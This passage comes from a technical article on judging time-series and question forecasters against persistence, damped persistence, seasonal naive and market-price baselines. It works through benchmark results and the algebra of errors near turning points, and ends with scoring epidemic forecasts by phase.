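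Penalising a model for copying the last value can make its forecasts much worse. Kosma and colleagues added a training penalty for forecasts that stayed near the last value when the series moved. On electricity use, this raised the LSTM's MSE from 3.6 to 29.0, nearly six times that of the last-value forecast. Training on changes in the series, as Laperre and colleagues did, is a better remedy because it doesn't reward the model for repeating the last value or for departing from it needlessly.

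### Shuffling the inputs

Another check is to reorder the inputs and see whether the forecasts change. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) describes such an experiment on three forecasters built from language models: Time-LLM, OneFitsAll and CALF. Shuffling the inputs barely changed their predictions, so they made little use of the order of the values. They were probably not copying the last value, because a full shuffle usually puts a different value last. They may have relied on something that shuffling leaves unchanged, such as the average of the inputs.

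An evaluator can test whether a model only repeats the latest value by keeping that value in place and shuffling the earlier ones. A model that only repeats the latest value will give the same forecast. So will a perfect model of red noise, in which only the latest value matters, so an unchanged forecast isn't necessarily a fault. If the forecasts get worse, the model uses the order of the earlier values, though possibly only to work out the time of day.

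### Comparison with damped persistence

The last comparison is with damped persistence, which moves the latest value part of the way back to the climatological mean. A model that beats persistence but only matches damped persistence has learned no more than to move its forecasts toward that mean.

The magnetic storm network passes this test. The six-hour autocorrelation of the index was about 0.80, so damping would lower the RMSE of persistence from 11.9 to about 11.2 nanotesla, while the network's RMSE was 9.6. The network had therefore learned something beyond the latest value, presumably from the solar wind, though not enough to forecast the start of a storm on time. A network could also beat damped persistence because it has an extra input, without having learned how the series itself evolves.

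### Series that are hard to predict

A model may fail all these checks because almost nothing in the series is predictable. Wan, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Collapse in Time-Series Foundation Models*, found that pretrained networks gave almost flat forecasts of hourly returns for 1,000 American stocks. The problem largely disappeared when they used the same procedure to forecast the stocks' trading volume, so the procedure was not broken.

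A forecast scaled to minimise squared error varies less than its target. If its correlation with the target is 0.1, its standard deviation is a tenth of the target's. It explains 1 per cent of the variance and looks flat on a plot. *Model-free quantification of time-series predictability* (2014) notes that the last value or the mean can be the best forecast of a series with very little predictive structure.

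But a model that produces a flat forecast may still be missing usable information. When Wan and colleagues also rewarded their models for ranking the stocks correctly within each hour, the correlation between forecast and actual returns across stocks nearly tripled, so the usual training had evidently left some of that information unused.

Economic series show a similar limit. *Macroeconomic Forecasting with Large Language Models* (2024) tested models including the pretrained networks Moirai and TimesFM on 120 series. Both did better as the correlation between successive values rose to about 0.8 or 0.9, but they lost most or all of their advantage over the study's benchmark on the few series where the correlation exceeded about 0.95.

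### Epidemics: eleven datasets and eleven spatial models

Epidemics should offer more to learn, because infections spread between people in ways a model could capture. In *SPATIALEPIBENCH*, Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2026) tested 11 neural networks that use a map of which regions border each other, so that an outbreak in one state can inform forecasts for its neighbours. They compared these networks with repeating the last value and with two other methods that treat each region separately. The 11 datasets covered influenza and COVID-19, including cases, hospital admissions and deaths, mostly in the United States.

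To imitate real use, Lyu and colleagues retrained each model from scratch every eight time steps on the latest 100 observations, then used it for the next eight forecast origins. The forecasts ran one to 28 days ahead for daily data and one to four weeks ahead for weekly data.

No method came closer to the outcome than the last value even half the time. Almost all the methods had clearly larger errors than the last value on most datasets. For influenza, all of them were less accurate than the last value one week ahead, but a few were slightly more accurate four weeks ahead.

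More surprisingly, all but two methods did significantly worse than persistence during outbreaks, with errors up to 12 per cent higher. Lyu and colleagues identified these periods of significant increase using the whole record, including what happened later. This selection should hurt persistence, which always predicts that the rise will stop.

Lyu and colleagues identify three causes:

- **Missed outbreaks.** All the methods forecast far too few cases during outbreaks and slightly too many at other times. In one month-long outbreak in Missouri, several predicted only a small rise, and others detected the outbreak only near its end.
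- **Zeros and outliers.** Late or batched reports produce sudden zeros and spikes. Leaving these out of the scoring improved many methods' errors relative to persistence by 10 to 25 per cent.
- **Uninformative borders.** Knowing which regions are neighbours helped little. An automated search tried more than 250 ways of using the map, and the resulting model beat the last value on six datasets. But removing all its spatial parts did no harm overall and often improved it.

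Adding knowledge about epidemics, such as weekday effects or the equations of a standard epidemic model, helped in some cases. With the best combination for each method and dataset, errors fell by 9 per cent on average and some methods became more accurate than persistence. This figure is optimistic because a forecaster would not know the best combination in advance.

The short training window may also explain part of the failure. A hundred daily observations cover just over three months, which is very little data for a neural network and may not include a single earlier wave. At least one of the daily series is a seven-day moving average, so successive values share six of their seven days, which makes persistence especially hard to beat one day ahead. The benchmark shows that these networks do badly with short histories and a map of borders, but it does not rule out better results with longer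 records or travel data.

### Last-value ranges on 2,217 series

*Report the Floor* compares a last-value forecast with 19 other methods on 2,217 series, including road traffic, electricity use and measurements from computer systems. The last-value forecast has a conformal range built from its own past errors. None of the 19 methods is a neural network, and all the forecasts are only one step ahead.

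The score for each range was its width plus a penalty for missing the outcome. On most series, the last-value range scored better than each of six methods that take their ranges from past values without training a model. It roughly tied with three others and lost to ten, all of them learned methods built on a regression on recent values. The best of these ten won on 76 per cent of the series. The results are a good reason to include the last-value range as a baseline, but they do not show that learned methods fail to beat it.

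The study tested one neural network, DeepNPTS, on six other datasets, forecasting up to 24 or 30 steps ahead. The network was badly overconfident. Its 95 per cent ranges contained only 66 per cent of the outcomes, compared with 76 per cent for the last-value ranges and 85 per cent for ranges around the seasonal naive forecast. Its forecasts still scored better than the last-value ones in 68 per cent of the test windows. On hourly data, the seasonal naive forecast began to outperform the last value after two or three hours.

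### An ocean model during cyclones

Tests of a Bay of Bengal model show why it helps to check several baselines. In *Too Rare to Learn*, Islam (2026) trained small neural networks to forecast the next day's surface temperature and salinity from the previous three days. One version received only ocean data, while the other also received maps of the position, strength and movement of any cyclone on the forecast day. Islam trained each version three times from different random starting points and tested both on 15 cyclones kept out of the training data.

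| Forecast | Skill against persistence (RMSE) |
|---|---|
| Climatology | −2.84 |
| Damped persistence | 0.01 |
| Ocean-only network | 0.05 to 0.16 |
| Network with cyclone maps | −0.48 to −0.08 |

If variance is constant, the scores of the two simple baselines both imply a correlation of about 0.96 between conditions on successive days, so damping adds almost nothing. The ocean-only network beat all three baselines in every run, so it had learned more than a return to normal.

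However, that advantage came entirely from salinity. Averaged over the three runs, the ocean-only network's salinity error was 0.190 units, compared with 0.226 for persistence. Its temperature error was 0.168 °C, compared with 0.141 °C for persistence, so yesterday's value was the better temperature forecast during a cyclone.

The cyclone maps made the forecasts worse even though they showed the storm's true position, which a real forecaster would not know exactly. Islam attributes this to the network having learned its response to storms from very few examples. The maps were blank on 92 per cent of the training days, and only five days had a storm stronger than 120 knots. When she gave the trained network a blank map during the test cyclones, its errors fell by 7.5 to 16.4 per cent. One of the network's three runs had trained poorly and accounts for the score of −0.48, but the other two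 also did worse than persistence.

### Foundation models and AI weather models

The strongest results for learned forecasters come from time-series foundation models. These large networks are pretrained on many series and can forecast a new one without further training. Their benchmarks mostly use the seasonal naive forecast as the baseline. The table gives skill measured by mean absolute scaled error.

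| Benchmark | Tasks | Model | Skill over seasonal naive |
|---|---|---|---|
| fev-bench | 100 | Chronos-2 | 0.36 |
| TIME | 98 | t0-beta | 0.34 |
| BOOM | 6,750 | Toto 2 with extra computation for each forecast | 0.43 |

The figures come from *TabPFN-3* (2026), *$t_0$* (2026) and *A Verifier from the Past* (2026). Chronos-2's skill rises to 0.47 for probability forecasts on fev-bench. These are large improvements across many kinds of data.

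A model may score well partly because it saw the test data in pretraining. Live benchmarks avoid this by scoring forecasts of values that do not exist yet. In *LiveHouse-TS* (2026), the foundation models TiRex and TimesFM-2.5 each had smaller errors than the seasonal naive forecast on nine of ten live data streams, which ranged from river levels to Wikipedia traffic. Chronos-2 did so on seven and the older Toto-1.0 on only two.

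A foundation model may lose to the seasonal naive forecast because the series is unpredictable. TS-Arena's *Statistical Baselines*, the guide to another live leaderboard, therefore seems to go too far when it states that such a model is almost certainly set up wrongly or suffering from bad data. Sales of slow-moving goods are hard even for good models to forecast. *When, Not How Much* (2026) tested whether models could predict when sales would happen in more than 26,000 product series from the grocery chain Favorita. On one common measure of ranking, eight of the ten foundation models scored below a reference method that needs no training, and two scored above it. On another measure, six of the ten beat the reference.

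Skill over the seasonal naive forecast also does not show that a model beats persistence. Some of that skill may come from using the latest level of the series, which the seasonal naive forecast does not use. In the European electricity test described earlier, Chronos-2 had much less skill against yesterday's price than against last week's.

AI weather models have also succeeded. Islam credits them with transforming forecasts several days ahead, but notes that they underpredict the peaks of severe storms. One model, FourCastNet, could not forecast Category 5 cyclones when its training data contained no cyclones of Category 3 or above. Wan and colleagues point to a likely reason for the weak peaks. A model trained on squared error learns to forecast the average of the possible outcomes, which is smoother than any of them. Such a forecast can have good skill against both persistence and climatology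 but still predict extremes poorly.

Persistence may be too easy to beat when forecasting images of moving features. *Surya* (Roy, Schmude and colleagues, 2025), which presents a foundation model for forecasting images of the Sun, reports an MSE of 0.594 for persistence at one hour ahead. A learned flow model with 642 parameters reduced this to 0.338, a skill of 0.43 relative to persistence. The Sun's rotation moves a feature at the centre of the image by about 15 pixels in an hour, so a model can beat persistence by a wide margin just by shifting the picture. The flow model is therefore a more useful baseline for Surya, which has 366 million parameters.

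### Forecasting questions and the market price

Language models also answer forecasting questions, such as whether a central bank will cut interest rates by a certain date. These questions often have no past series to repeat, but if people are betting on the answer, the current market price is an equivalent baseline. A price of 0.36 implies a chance of about 36 per cent, and a model that reads the price and repeats it adds no information.

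ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, takes half its questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. The question data include the price from ten days before the forecast is due. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated what a forecaster would score by copying that price. The published index is

100 × (1 − √(adjusted Brier score))

The adjustment accounts for the difficulty of the questions, as measured by the Brier score of the market price on the due date. That price had an average Brier score of 0.0769, and the older price shown to forecasters had a score about 0.0076 worse. Copying the older price therefore scores 100 × (1 − √0.0845), or 70.9. Always answering 50 per cent would score about 50.

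As of 11 August 2026, 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard scored no better than a forecaster that copies the price. Giving the benchmark's own baseline models the price raised their score from 51.5 to 68.1, still below the score for copying it. The superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, scored 75.6, and the best AI system, Cassi, scored 76.6.

Dominus also tested 527 entries individually. After correcting for the number of tests, he found 442 significantly worse than the market and none significantly better. The test used the market price from the due date, although he describes it as the price forecasters were shown. The due-date price is newer and harder to beat, so some of the 442 may have matched the price they saw. However, a model with internet access could look up a newer price, so the score for copying could be as high as 72.3.

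Cassi and the superforecasters came closest to beating the due-date price. Each would be significantly better than the price if tested alone, and Dominus argues that this is a fair reading because other people had singled them out before his analysis. The superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.083, compared with 0.100 for the market, a skill of 0.17, but on only 57 questions, all from July 2024.

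One model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices. The model may have copied the prices, but a good independent forecaster would also often agree with an accurate market. The same ambiguity arises when a forecast stays close to the last value. A more informative test is whether, on questions where a model departs from the price, the outcomes tend to fall on the same side of the price as its forecasts.

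## Why persistence beats trend extrapolation near a turning point

An average skill score can hide large differences between parts of a cycle. Near a turning point, persistence usually has a smaller error than a forecast that extends the recent trend. A smooth series changes little around its peak, so a persistence forecast made there has only a small error, even though it doesn't predict the coming fall. The trend forecast overshoots because it continues the earlier rise.

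Zarnowitz (1967), in *Yardsticks of Predictive Performance*, made the same point about economic series and found that the same-change forecast does better only on smooth series with persistent trends. A simple wave shows how large persistence's advantage is and how long it lasts.

### The two errors on a smooth wave

Let the series be y(t) = A cos(wt), with amplitude A and w equal to 2π divided by the cycle length. The forecast horizon is h, and the phase at the forecast origin is p = wt, which is zero at the peak and negative on the way up to it. The same-change forecast here repeats the change over the previous h steps, whereas the first section multiplied the latest one-step change by h.

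The persistence error, forecast minus outcome, is

A cos p − A cos(p + wh) = 2A sin(p + wh/2) sin(wh/2)

The same-change forecast is 2y(t) − y(t − h), so its error is

2A cos p − A cos(p − wh) − A cos(p + wh) = 4A cos p sin²(wh/2)

The persistence error depends on how much the series changes over the horizon, while the same-change error depends on how much that change differs from the previous one. At the midpoint of a rise, the series moves fastest but at a steady speed, so persistence does badly and the same-change forecast is exactly right. At the peak (p = 0), the series has almost stopped but is reversing direction, so the same-change error is 4A sin²(wh/2), twice the persistence error of 2A sin²(wh/2).

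Suppose the cycle lasts 52 weeks, the amplitude is 100 and forecasts are made four weeks ahead. At the peak the series stands at 100, up from 88.5 four weeks earlier. Persistence predicts 100 and the same-change rule predicts 111.5. Four weeks later the series is back at 88.5, so persistence misses by 11.5 and the same-change rule by 22.9.

| Origin, in weeks from the peak | Latest value | Outcome | Persistence error | Same-change error |
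|---|---|---|---|---|
| −13 (steepest rise) | 0 | 46.5 | 46.5 | 0 |
| −8 | 56.8 | 88.5 | 31.7 | 13.0 |
| −5 | 82.3 | 99.3 | 17.0 | 18.9 |
| −2 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 0 | 22.2 |
| 0 (peak) | 100 | 88.5 | 11.5 | 22.9 |
| 2 | 97.1 | 74.9 | 22.2 | 22.2 |
| 4 | 88.5 | 56.8 | 31.7 | 20.3 |
| 13 (steepest fall) | 0 | −46.5 | 46.5 | 0 |

A persistence forecast made two weeks before the peak is exactly right four weeks ahead, because the series rises for two weeks and then falls for two weeks, back to the same value.

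To find where persistence wins, set its error below the same-change error and divide both sides by cos p cos(wh/2). The condition becomes

−3 tan(wh/2) < tan p < tan(wh/2)

In the example, persistence wins for origins from about 5.3 weeks before the peak to 2 weeks after it, and the same holds around the trough. When the horizon h is short compared with the cycle, each tangent is close to its angle, and the rule simplifies to a window from 1.5h before the turn to 0.5h after it. Most of the advantage therefore comes before the turn, when the trend forecast extends a rise that is about to end.

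These stretches add up to only 14.5 of the 52 weeks. Over the whole cycle, the same-change forecast has an RMSE of 16.2, compared with 33.8 for persistence. On a noise-free wave, it beats persistence at horizons shorter than a sixth of the cycle, or 8.7 weeks here. At that horizon, both have the same RMSE as the long-run mean.

### Noise favours persistence

Measurement noise widens the region where persistence beats the same-change forecast. Suppose each measurement has an independent error with variance s² (earlier, s² was the variance of the series itself). The persistence error contains the noise in two measurements, the latest value and the outcome, which adds 2s² to its expected squared error. The same-change error contains 2y(t), y(t − h) and y(t + h). Doubling a value quadruples the variance of its error, so the noise adds 4s² + s² + s² = 6s².

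| Noise standard deviation | Persistence wins, in weeks around each turn | Persistence RMSE over the cycle | Same-change RMSE over the cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.3 before to 2.0 after | 33.8 | 16.2 |
| 10 | 6.7 before to 3.4 after | 36.7 | 29.4 |
| 20 | 10.4 before to 7.1 after | 44.1 | 51.6 |

Persistence is the better forecast over the whole cycle once the standard deviation of the noise reaches about 15. Above about 24, it has the lower expected squared error at every phase, including the steepest part of the rise.

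Using only the latest weekly change, multiplied by four, reduces the trend forecast's noise-free miss at the peak from 22.9 to 14.4 but amplifies the noise. With a noise standard deviation of 10, its RMSE at the peak is about 66, compared with 18 for persistence. Measuring the trend over a longer span averages out more noise but reaches further back into the rise, so an eight-week trend misses the noise-free value by 33.

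*Forecasting with moving averages* (Nau, 2014) shows this delay in American housing starts, which peaked at an annual rate of 2.27 million in January 2006. Nau used Holt's method, which keeps smoothed estimates of the level and the trend. With data up to May 2006, the estimated trend was still a rise of 4,300 a month, and by October it was a fall of 20,800 a month.

Once the fall was under way, the trend became useful. Starting from August 2007, Holt's method predicted 806,000 for July 2009. The outcome was 581,000, so the forecast was 225,000 too high. The published trend implies a level of about 1.35 million in August 2007, so a flat forecast from that level would have missed by about 770,000, over three times as much.

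### Correlation between successive changes

The two forecasts can also be compared on series that aren't waves. Let D be the mean squared change over one horizon, and c the correlation between one such change and the next. If the changes average zero and their variance is constant, persistence has an MSE of D, and the same-change forecast, which repeats the last change, has an MSE of 2D(1 − c). The same-change forecast therefore has the lower MSE only if c exceeds 0.5. In a random walk c is zero, so the same-change forecast has twice the MSE of persistence.

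Hurricane winds fall between these cases. Azizi, Tam and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the added value of human forecaster discussions*, used both rules as baselines for forecasting a storm's maximum wind 24 hours ahead. Over 1,150 cases from 66 storms, the RMSE was 19.3 knots for persistence and 23.6 knots for repeating the previous day's change. By the formula, c was at most about 0.25, and probably lower, because the trend rule predicted no change when there was no measurement from exactly 24 hours earlier, which brought the two RMSEs closer together.

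Azizi and colleagues caution that past changes are still informative despite this result. The same algebra supports this, since adding only a fraction k of the latest change gives an MSE of D(1 − 2kc + k²), which is lowest when k = c. For these storms, the best forecast would add up to a quarter of the previous day's change, but its RMSE would be only about 3 per cent lower than that of persistence.

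On the example wave, the best fraction of the trend to use is 0.89 without noise, 0.68 when the noise has a standard deviation of 10, and 0.32 when it is 20. At the highest noise level, using that fraction gives an RMSE of 41.9, compared with 44.1 for persistence and 51.6 for the full trend.

### What damping the trend buys

Business forecasters use a version of this idea called the damped trend. It differs from damped persistence, which shrinks the departure from a usual level. Gardner recalls wanting a new way to extrapolate trends because forecasts of demand for repair and maintenance parts were too high, which usually leads to excess stock. Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, added a damping factor φ to Holt's method. If L is the estimated level and g the estimated trend per step, the forecast for h steps ahead is

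L + (φ + φ² + … + φʰ) × g

The forecast is a straight line when φ = 1 and flat when φ = 0. For values of φ in between, it levels off at L + gφ/(1 − φ).

For the wave, L is the latest value and g is the average weekly change over the last four weeks. With φ = 0.8, the forecast adds 2.36 weeks' worth of trend instead of four. At the peak it misses by 18.2, compared with 11.5 for persistence and 22.9 for the full trend. At the steepest point it misses by 19.0, while persistence misses by 46.5 and the full trend is exact. Damping is thus less accurate than the full trend in mid-rise but overshoots less at the peak, where any upward trend makes the forecast worse than persistence.

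Gardner and McKenzie (2011), in *Why the damped trend works*, explain φ as a measure of how long trends last, drawing on their theoretical paper *Damped trend exponential smoothing*. Suppose that at each step the trend continues with probability φ, and otherwise switches to a new slope that is zero on average. The present trend survives i steps with probability φⁱ, so its slope g contributes φⁱg on average at that step. Adding these contributions gives the damped-trend formula. With φ = 0.8, a trend lasts five steps on average. The forecast averages over the possible dates of the next turn, so it is too high if the turn has come and too low if it has not.

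The 1985 paper tested the method on 1,001 yearly, quarterly and monthly series, mostly from business and economics. The mean absolute percentage error was 16.2% with damping allowed and 18.1% with a straight trend. The gap grew with the horizon, from 8.3% versus 8.7% at one step to 21.7% versus 24.8% at eighteen steps. The medians were much closer, at 8.4% and 8.8%, so much of the benefit came from avoiding very large errors.

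In a subset of 111 of those series, most of the yearly series had strong trends, and the fitted method damped only about a fifth of them, which barely changed accuracy. It damped more than 70 per cent of the quarterly and monthly series, whose trends were more erratic, and improved their forecasts. A rival system that damped every trend made some extremely large errors. Gardner's 2006 review, *Exponential smoothing*, nevertheless concluded that it was still difficult to beat using a damped trend for every series, an approach in which the fitting can leave φ close to 1.

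Those tests do not isolate turning points. The closest evidence comes from series whose recent trend conflicts with what people know about its causes. *Golden Rule of Forecasting* (Armstrong and colleagues, 2015) calls these contrary series. A rising series whose causes now push it downwards may well be near a peak. For 20 yearly contrary series, removing the trend from Holt's method lowered the median percentage error by 18 per cent one year ahead and by 40 per cent six years ahead. Across four further datasets, including Chinese epidemics and US Navy personnel numbers, the reductions averaged 17 per cent one step ahead and 43 per cent at long horizons.

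Without its trend, Holt's method gives a flat forecast at the smoothed recent level, so it resembles persistence. But the rule depends on judgement, because experts must identify the causes before the trend changes. Armstrong and colleagues also advise against damping a trend with strong and lasting causes, such as the growth of computing power.

### Climatology, medians and damped persistence at the peak

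Persistence beats trend extrapolation at the peak, but several other simple baselines can do even better. The table gives their errors for forecasts of the same noise-free wave four weeks ahead.

| Baseline | Error from the peak | Error from the steepest rise |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 11.5 | 46.5 |
| Same-change | 22.9 | 0 |
| Damped persistence | 0 | 46.5 |
| Nine-week trailing median | 0 | 92.9 |
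| 27-week trailing median | 88.5 | 112.8 |
| Long-run mean | 88.5 | 46.5 |
| Seasonal climatology, cycle on time | 0 | 0 |

Damped persistence is exact for a forecast made at the peak. The wave's autocorrelation at four weeks is 0.885, so the forecast is 88.5, which matches the outcome. Damping always pulls the forecast towards the midline, and the series also moves that way from the peak. For a forecast made two weeks before the peak, however, plain persistence is exact and damped persistence is 11.1 too low.

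The nine-week median is right for a different reason. During the rise it lags the series by four weeks, and the wave is symmetric around its peak, so the median at the peak equals the value four weeks later. With another window or horizon, the match would disappear. A forecast made four weeks after the peak using this median predicts 97.1 and misses by 40.3, compared with 31.7 for persistence. The 27-week median covers the whole rise from trough to peak, so at the peak it still predicts the midline.

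Seasonal climatology is perfect only if every cycle has the same timing and height. If this year's peak arrives four weeks early, the normal value for the target date is 100 and the forecast misses by 11.5, the same as persistence. If the peak arrives four weeks late, the normal value is 56.8 and the forecast misses by 31.7. In a year with an amplitude of 150, a climatology forecast made at the peak is 44.3 too low, while persistence is 17.2 too high.

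Variable timing also flattens the peak of the seasonal average. If past peak dates have a standard deviation of four weeks, the average over many years peaks at only about 89, even though every year reached 100. Even with a good seasonal record, a forecaster can therefore find persistence more accurate near the top of a cycle that is unusually high, early or late.

### When the advantage shrinks

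A model that knows the period and the midline needs only two values to forecast the noise-free wave perfectly at every phase:

y(t + h) = 2 cos(wh) × y(t) − y(t − h)

In the example, 2 cos(wh) is 1.77, so the forecast from the peak is 177.1 − 88.5, which gives 88.5 when rounded only at the end. The same-change rule has the same form with 2 in place of 1.77, as if the cycle were infinitely long. Even a rough estimate of the period helps, since the cosine formula beats persistence at the peak for any assumed cycle between about 42 and 74 weeks.

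Noise adds about 5.1s² to the formula's expected squared error. With a noise standard deviation of s = 10, the formula's RMSE is 22.7 at every phase. That is far better than persistence over the whole cycle (36.7) but worse than persistence at the peak (18.2). To beat persistence at the peak despite the noise, the model has to estimate the wave from many past values instead of two.

Persistence has a larger error at a sharp reversal because the series has no flat top. Suppose the series rises in a straight line from −100 to 100 over 26 weeks and then falls at the same speed. At the peak, persistence misses by 30.8 and the same-change forecast by 61.5. The same-change error is still twice the persistence error, but the persistence error is nearly three times as large as on the smooth wave. Persistence is also the more accurate forecast over a shorter stretch, from 0.75h before the turn to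 0.5h after it.

The ratio of the two errors changes when the series rises and falls at different rates. If it rises by b per week and then falls by d per week, a forecast made at the peak for h weeks ahead has an error of dh under persistence and (b + d)h under the same-change forecast. The same-change error is a third larger than the persistence error if the fall is three times as steep as the rise, but four times as large if the fall is a third as steep. Persistence therefore has the smallest relative advantage when a slow rise is followed by a steep fall.

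The persistence error at a peak is hard to anticipate when the cycle is irregular. If the next cycle lasts 20 weeks instead of 52, a four-week persistence forecast from its peak misses by 69, six times the error for the 52-week cycle. The 1.5h and 0.5h limits are also of little use in advance, because nobody knows when the next turn will come. A forecaster who knew the series had just peaked could predict a fall and would have no reason to use persistence.

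Large, fast fluctuations at the peak have a similar effect. If they are independent from week to week with a standard deviation of 20, persistence still beats the same-change forecast at the peak, with an RMSE of 30.5 against 54.1, but the average of the last four values does better than both, with an RMSE of 24.1. *Establishing baseline model performances for optical turbulence forecasting* (2026) tests this kind of average as a form of persistence for the air turbulence that blurs light, using the averaging period that gives the lowest RMSE.

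### A small error and a small possible gain

A better model can improve considerably on persistence even when persistence's error is small. At the peak of the noise-free wave, for example, the two-value formula removes the error entirely. Hewamalage and colleagues explain that in a random walk, no forecast from past values can improve on persistence, even though persistence can miss by a wide margin.

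With noise, the possible gain depends on the phase. A model that uses the exact wave still cannot predict the noise in the outcome, so with a noise standard deviation of 10, its RMSE is 10 at every phase.

| Forecast origin | Persistence RMSE | Largest possible reduction | Highest possible skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks before the peak | 14.1 | 4.1 | 0.29 |
| Peak | 18.2 | 8.2 | 0.45 |
| Steepest rise | 48.6 | 38.6 | 0.79 |

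A skill of 0.25 would be most of what is possible two weeks before the peak, but a poor result in the middle of the rise. *The ecological forecast limit revisited* (2024) defines the relative forecast limit as the first horizon at which a model no longer beats its reference, and treats this limit separately from other kinds of predictability. Near a peak, a model can reach that limit while its forecasts are still accurate enough to be useful.

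Skill ratios are also unstable where the baseline's error is small. Suppose a model's forecasts are off by exactly 5 at every phase of the noise-free wave. Its skill against persistence is 0.89 at the steepest rise and 0.56 at the peak. One week before the peak, persistence is off by only 5.8 and the model's skill is 0.13. The skill is −0.73 at 1.5 weeks before the peak and minus infinity at two weeks before, where persistence has no error.

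Averaging many such ratios does not help, even over a long record. *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* points out that relative errors have an undefined mean and infinite variance, so new extreme values keep shifting the average.

As with separate days or series, the remedy is to add up the errors within each phase before dividing. Over the eight weekly origins from five weeks before the peak to two weeks after it, persistence is off by 11.3 on average, and the model's skill is 0.56. The evaluator should also report the reduction in error in the original units, here 6.3. A record of ten cycles supplies only about ten independent cases for this comparison, however many weekly forecasts it contains.

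## Scoring each phase of a cycle separately: COVID-19 and influenza

A model can beat persistence over a whole epidemic and still lose to it at the peak. Suppose a model and a persistence forecast of weekly cases have the average errors below, with the same number of weeks in each phase.

| Phase | Persistence error | Model error | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise | 40 | 24 | 0.40 |
| Peak | 10 | 14 | −0.40 |
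| Both | 25 | 19 | 0.24 |

Someone who saw only the overall skill of 0.24 would expect the model to improve on last week's figure at the peak, where it is worse. The overall score also depends on how long each phase lasts. It is 0.34 if three quarters of the weeks are in the rise and 0.06 if only one quarter are, although the model performs the same within each phase in both cases.

### How to score by phase

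Scoring by phase adds four steps to an ordinary skill calculation:

1. Write down a rule that assigns every week to a phase.
2. Decide whether a forecast belongs to the phase of its origin or to the phase of its target week.
3. For each phase and horizon, add up the errors of the model and of the baseline on the same cases, and calculate skill from the two totals.
4. Count how many separate turns the record contains.

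A rule for identifying phases needs a threshold for what counts as a change. *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England* (Kennedy, Ferguson and colleagues, 2026) describes the threshold that the UK Health Security Agency uses for hospital admissions. The agency counts a rise or fall of at least 20 per cent over 14 days as an increase or decrease, and anything smaller as stable. An evaluator could extend this to phases by calling a stable week a peak if the last clear change was an increase, and a trough if it was a decrease.

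The choice between origin and target matters because a forecast for a peak week usually starts during the rise. The noise-free wave from the previous section, for example, has a 52-week cycle and an amplitude of 100. If the peak phase is the five weeks centred on the peak, persistence forecasts four weeks ahead have an average error of 11.3 under either choice. But on average, forecasts made in those weeks are too high because the series then falls, while forecasts for those weeks are too low because they start from a lower point on the way up.

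Grouping forecasts by target instead of origin also shifts the weeks in which persistence beats the same-change forecast. That period runs from 5.3 weeks before the peak to 2 weeks after it when forecasts are grouped by origin, and from 1.3 weeks before to 6 weeks after when they are grouped by target, so most of the advantage then appears in the scores for the decline. Mixing horizons further blurs the timing, because one-week and four-week forecasts for the same peak week start from very different points in the cycle.

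A pause in forecasting can leave a phase with no forecasts to score. The UK agency paused its forecasts over Christmas 2024, and the influenza wave peaked during the pause. Kennedy and colleagues could study that peak only by running the models again afterwards.

The fourth step is necessary because a peak in fifty states may be a single national event. If n places have scores with an average correlation of ρ between them, they are equivalent to

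n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent places. For 51 places and a correlation of 0.3, that is about three.

### Peaks are known only afterwards

In the middle of an epidemic, forecasters can't tell whether a stall in the growth of cases is a peak or a pause. Suppose growth stalls 20 times. Cases then fall by 20 after 8 of the stalls and rise by 20 after the other 12. A persistence forecast misses by 20 every time. A forecaster who predicts a fall of 20 at every stall is exactly right 8 times and misses by 40 the other 12 times, for an average error of 24.

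Persistence is the better forecast over the 20 stalls. But an evaluator who later scores only the 8 real peaks will find that the second forecaster was perfect. Judging forecasts only on cases chosen by their outcome rewards a forecaster who always predicts that outcome, a problem known as the forecaster's dilemma.

A simulation in *Forecaster's Dilemma* shows how large the effect can be. Each of 10,000 outcomes is the sum of a part the forecaster knows, with a variance of 1/3, and an unpredictable part, with a variance of 2/3. The best possible forecast is the known part. An "extremist" always adds 2.5 to it, which is far too much when the outcomes have a standard deviation of 1.

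| Forecast | Mean absolute error, all cases | Mean absolute error, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Long-run mean | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist has by far the largest error overall but the smallest error among the highest outcomes. Very high outcomes mostly occur when the unpredictable part is large, which no forecast can anticipate. When the outcome is 2, the best possible forecast averages only 0.67. The problem shrinks as the predictable part grows, and when that part is large enough, the best possible forecast also has the smallest error among the highest outcomes.

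Selecting low outcomes causes the opposite error. Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, gives the example of a supermarket item that sells nothing on a given day. The expected number of sales was above zero, so the forecast was too high. Similarly, an evaluator who selects the lowest weeks of an epidemic will tend to find that good forecasts overpredicted them.

One remedy is to publish the scores for every phase. The 12 false alarms in the example then count against the second forecaster in the rising phase, where the error is 40, compared with 20 for persistence. The peak score still overstates that forecaster's skill, but readers can also see the larger error in the rising phase that came with it.

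A better remedy is to classify each forecast using only the data available at its origin. The 20 per cent rule above can work this way if it compares the latest value with earlier ones. It puts all 20 stalls, both real peaks and pauses, in one group, where persistence wins by 20 to 24. This group also matches the situation a forecaster faces.

Tichy recommends grouping outcomes by the forecast value. If a forecaster predicts 100 cases many times, the actual counts should average about 100. The second forecaster fails this check because they predicted a fall of 20 at every stall, when cases rose by 4 on average. The check detects bias but does not by itself show which of two unbiased forecasts is more accurate.

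Evaluators who mainly care about very high values can use the threshold-weighted continuous ranked probability score, which squares the error in the forecast probability of exceeding each high threshold and adds up the results. It includes quiet cases, so false alarms still count. In the simulation, the extremist scored 0.575 for values above 1.64, while the best possible forecast scored 0.018 and the long-run distribution 0.019. However, the score emphasises high values rather than turning points, and a small wave can peak well below the threshold. *Forecaster's Dilemma* also found that weighted scores were generally no better than ordinary ones at detecting the superior forecast.

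### COVID-19 cases in the United States, 2020 to 2021

Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, scored a large set of forecasts by phase. Teams submitted them to the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub between July 2020 and December 2021, predicting weekly reported cases one to four weeks ahead. The results show how models performed against a new virus at that time, not how current models would perform.

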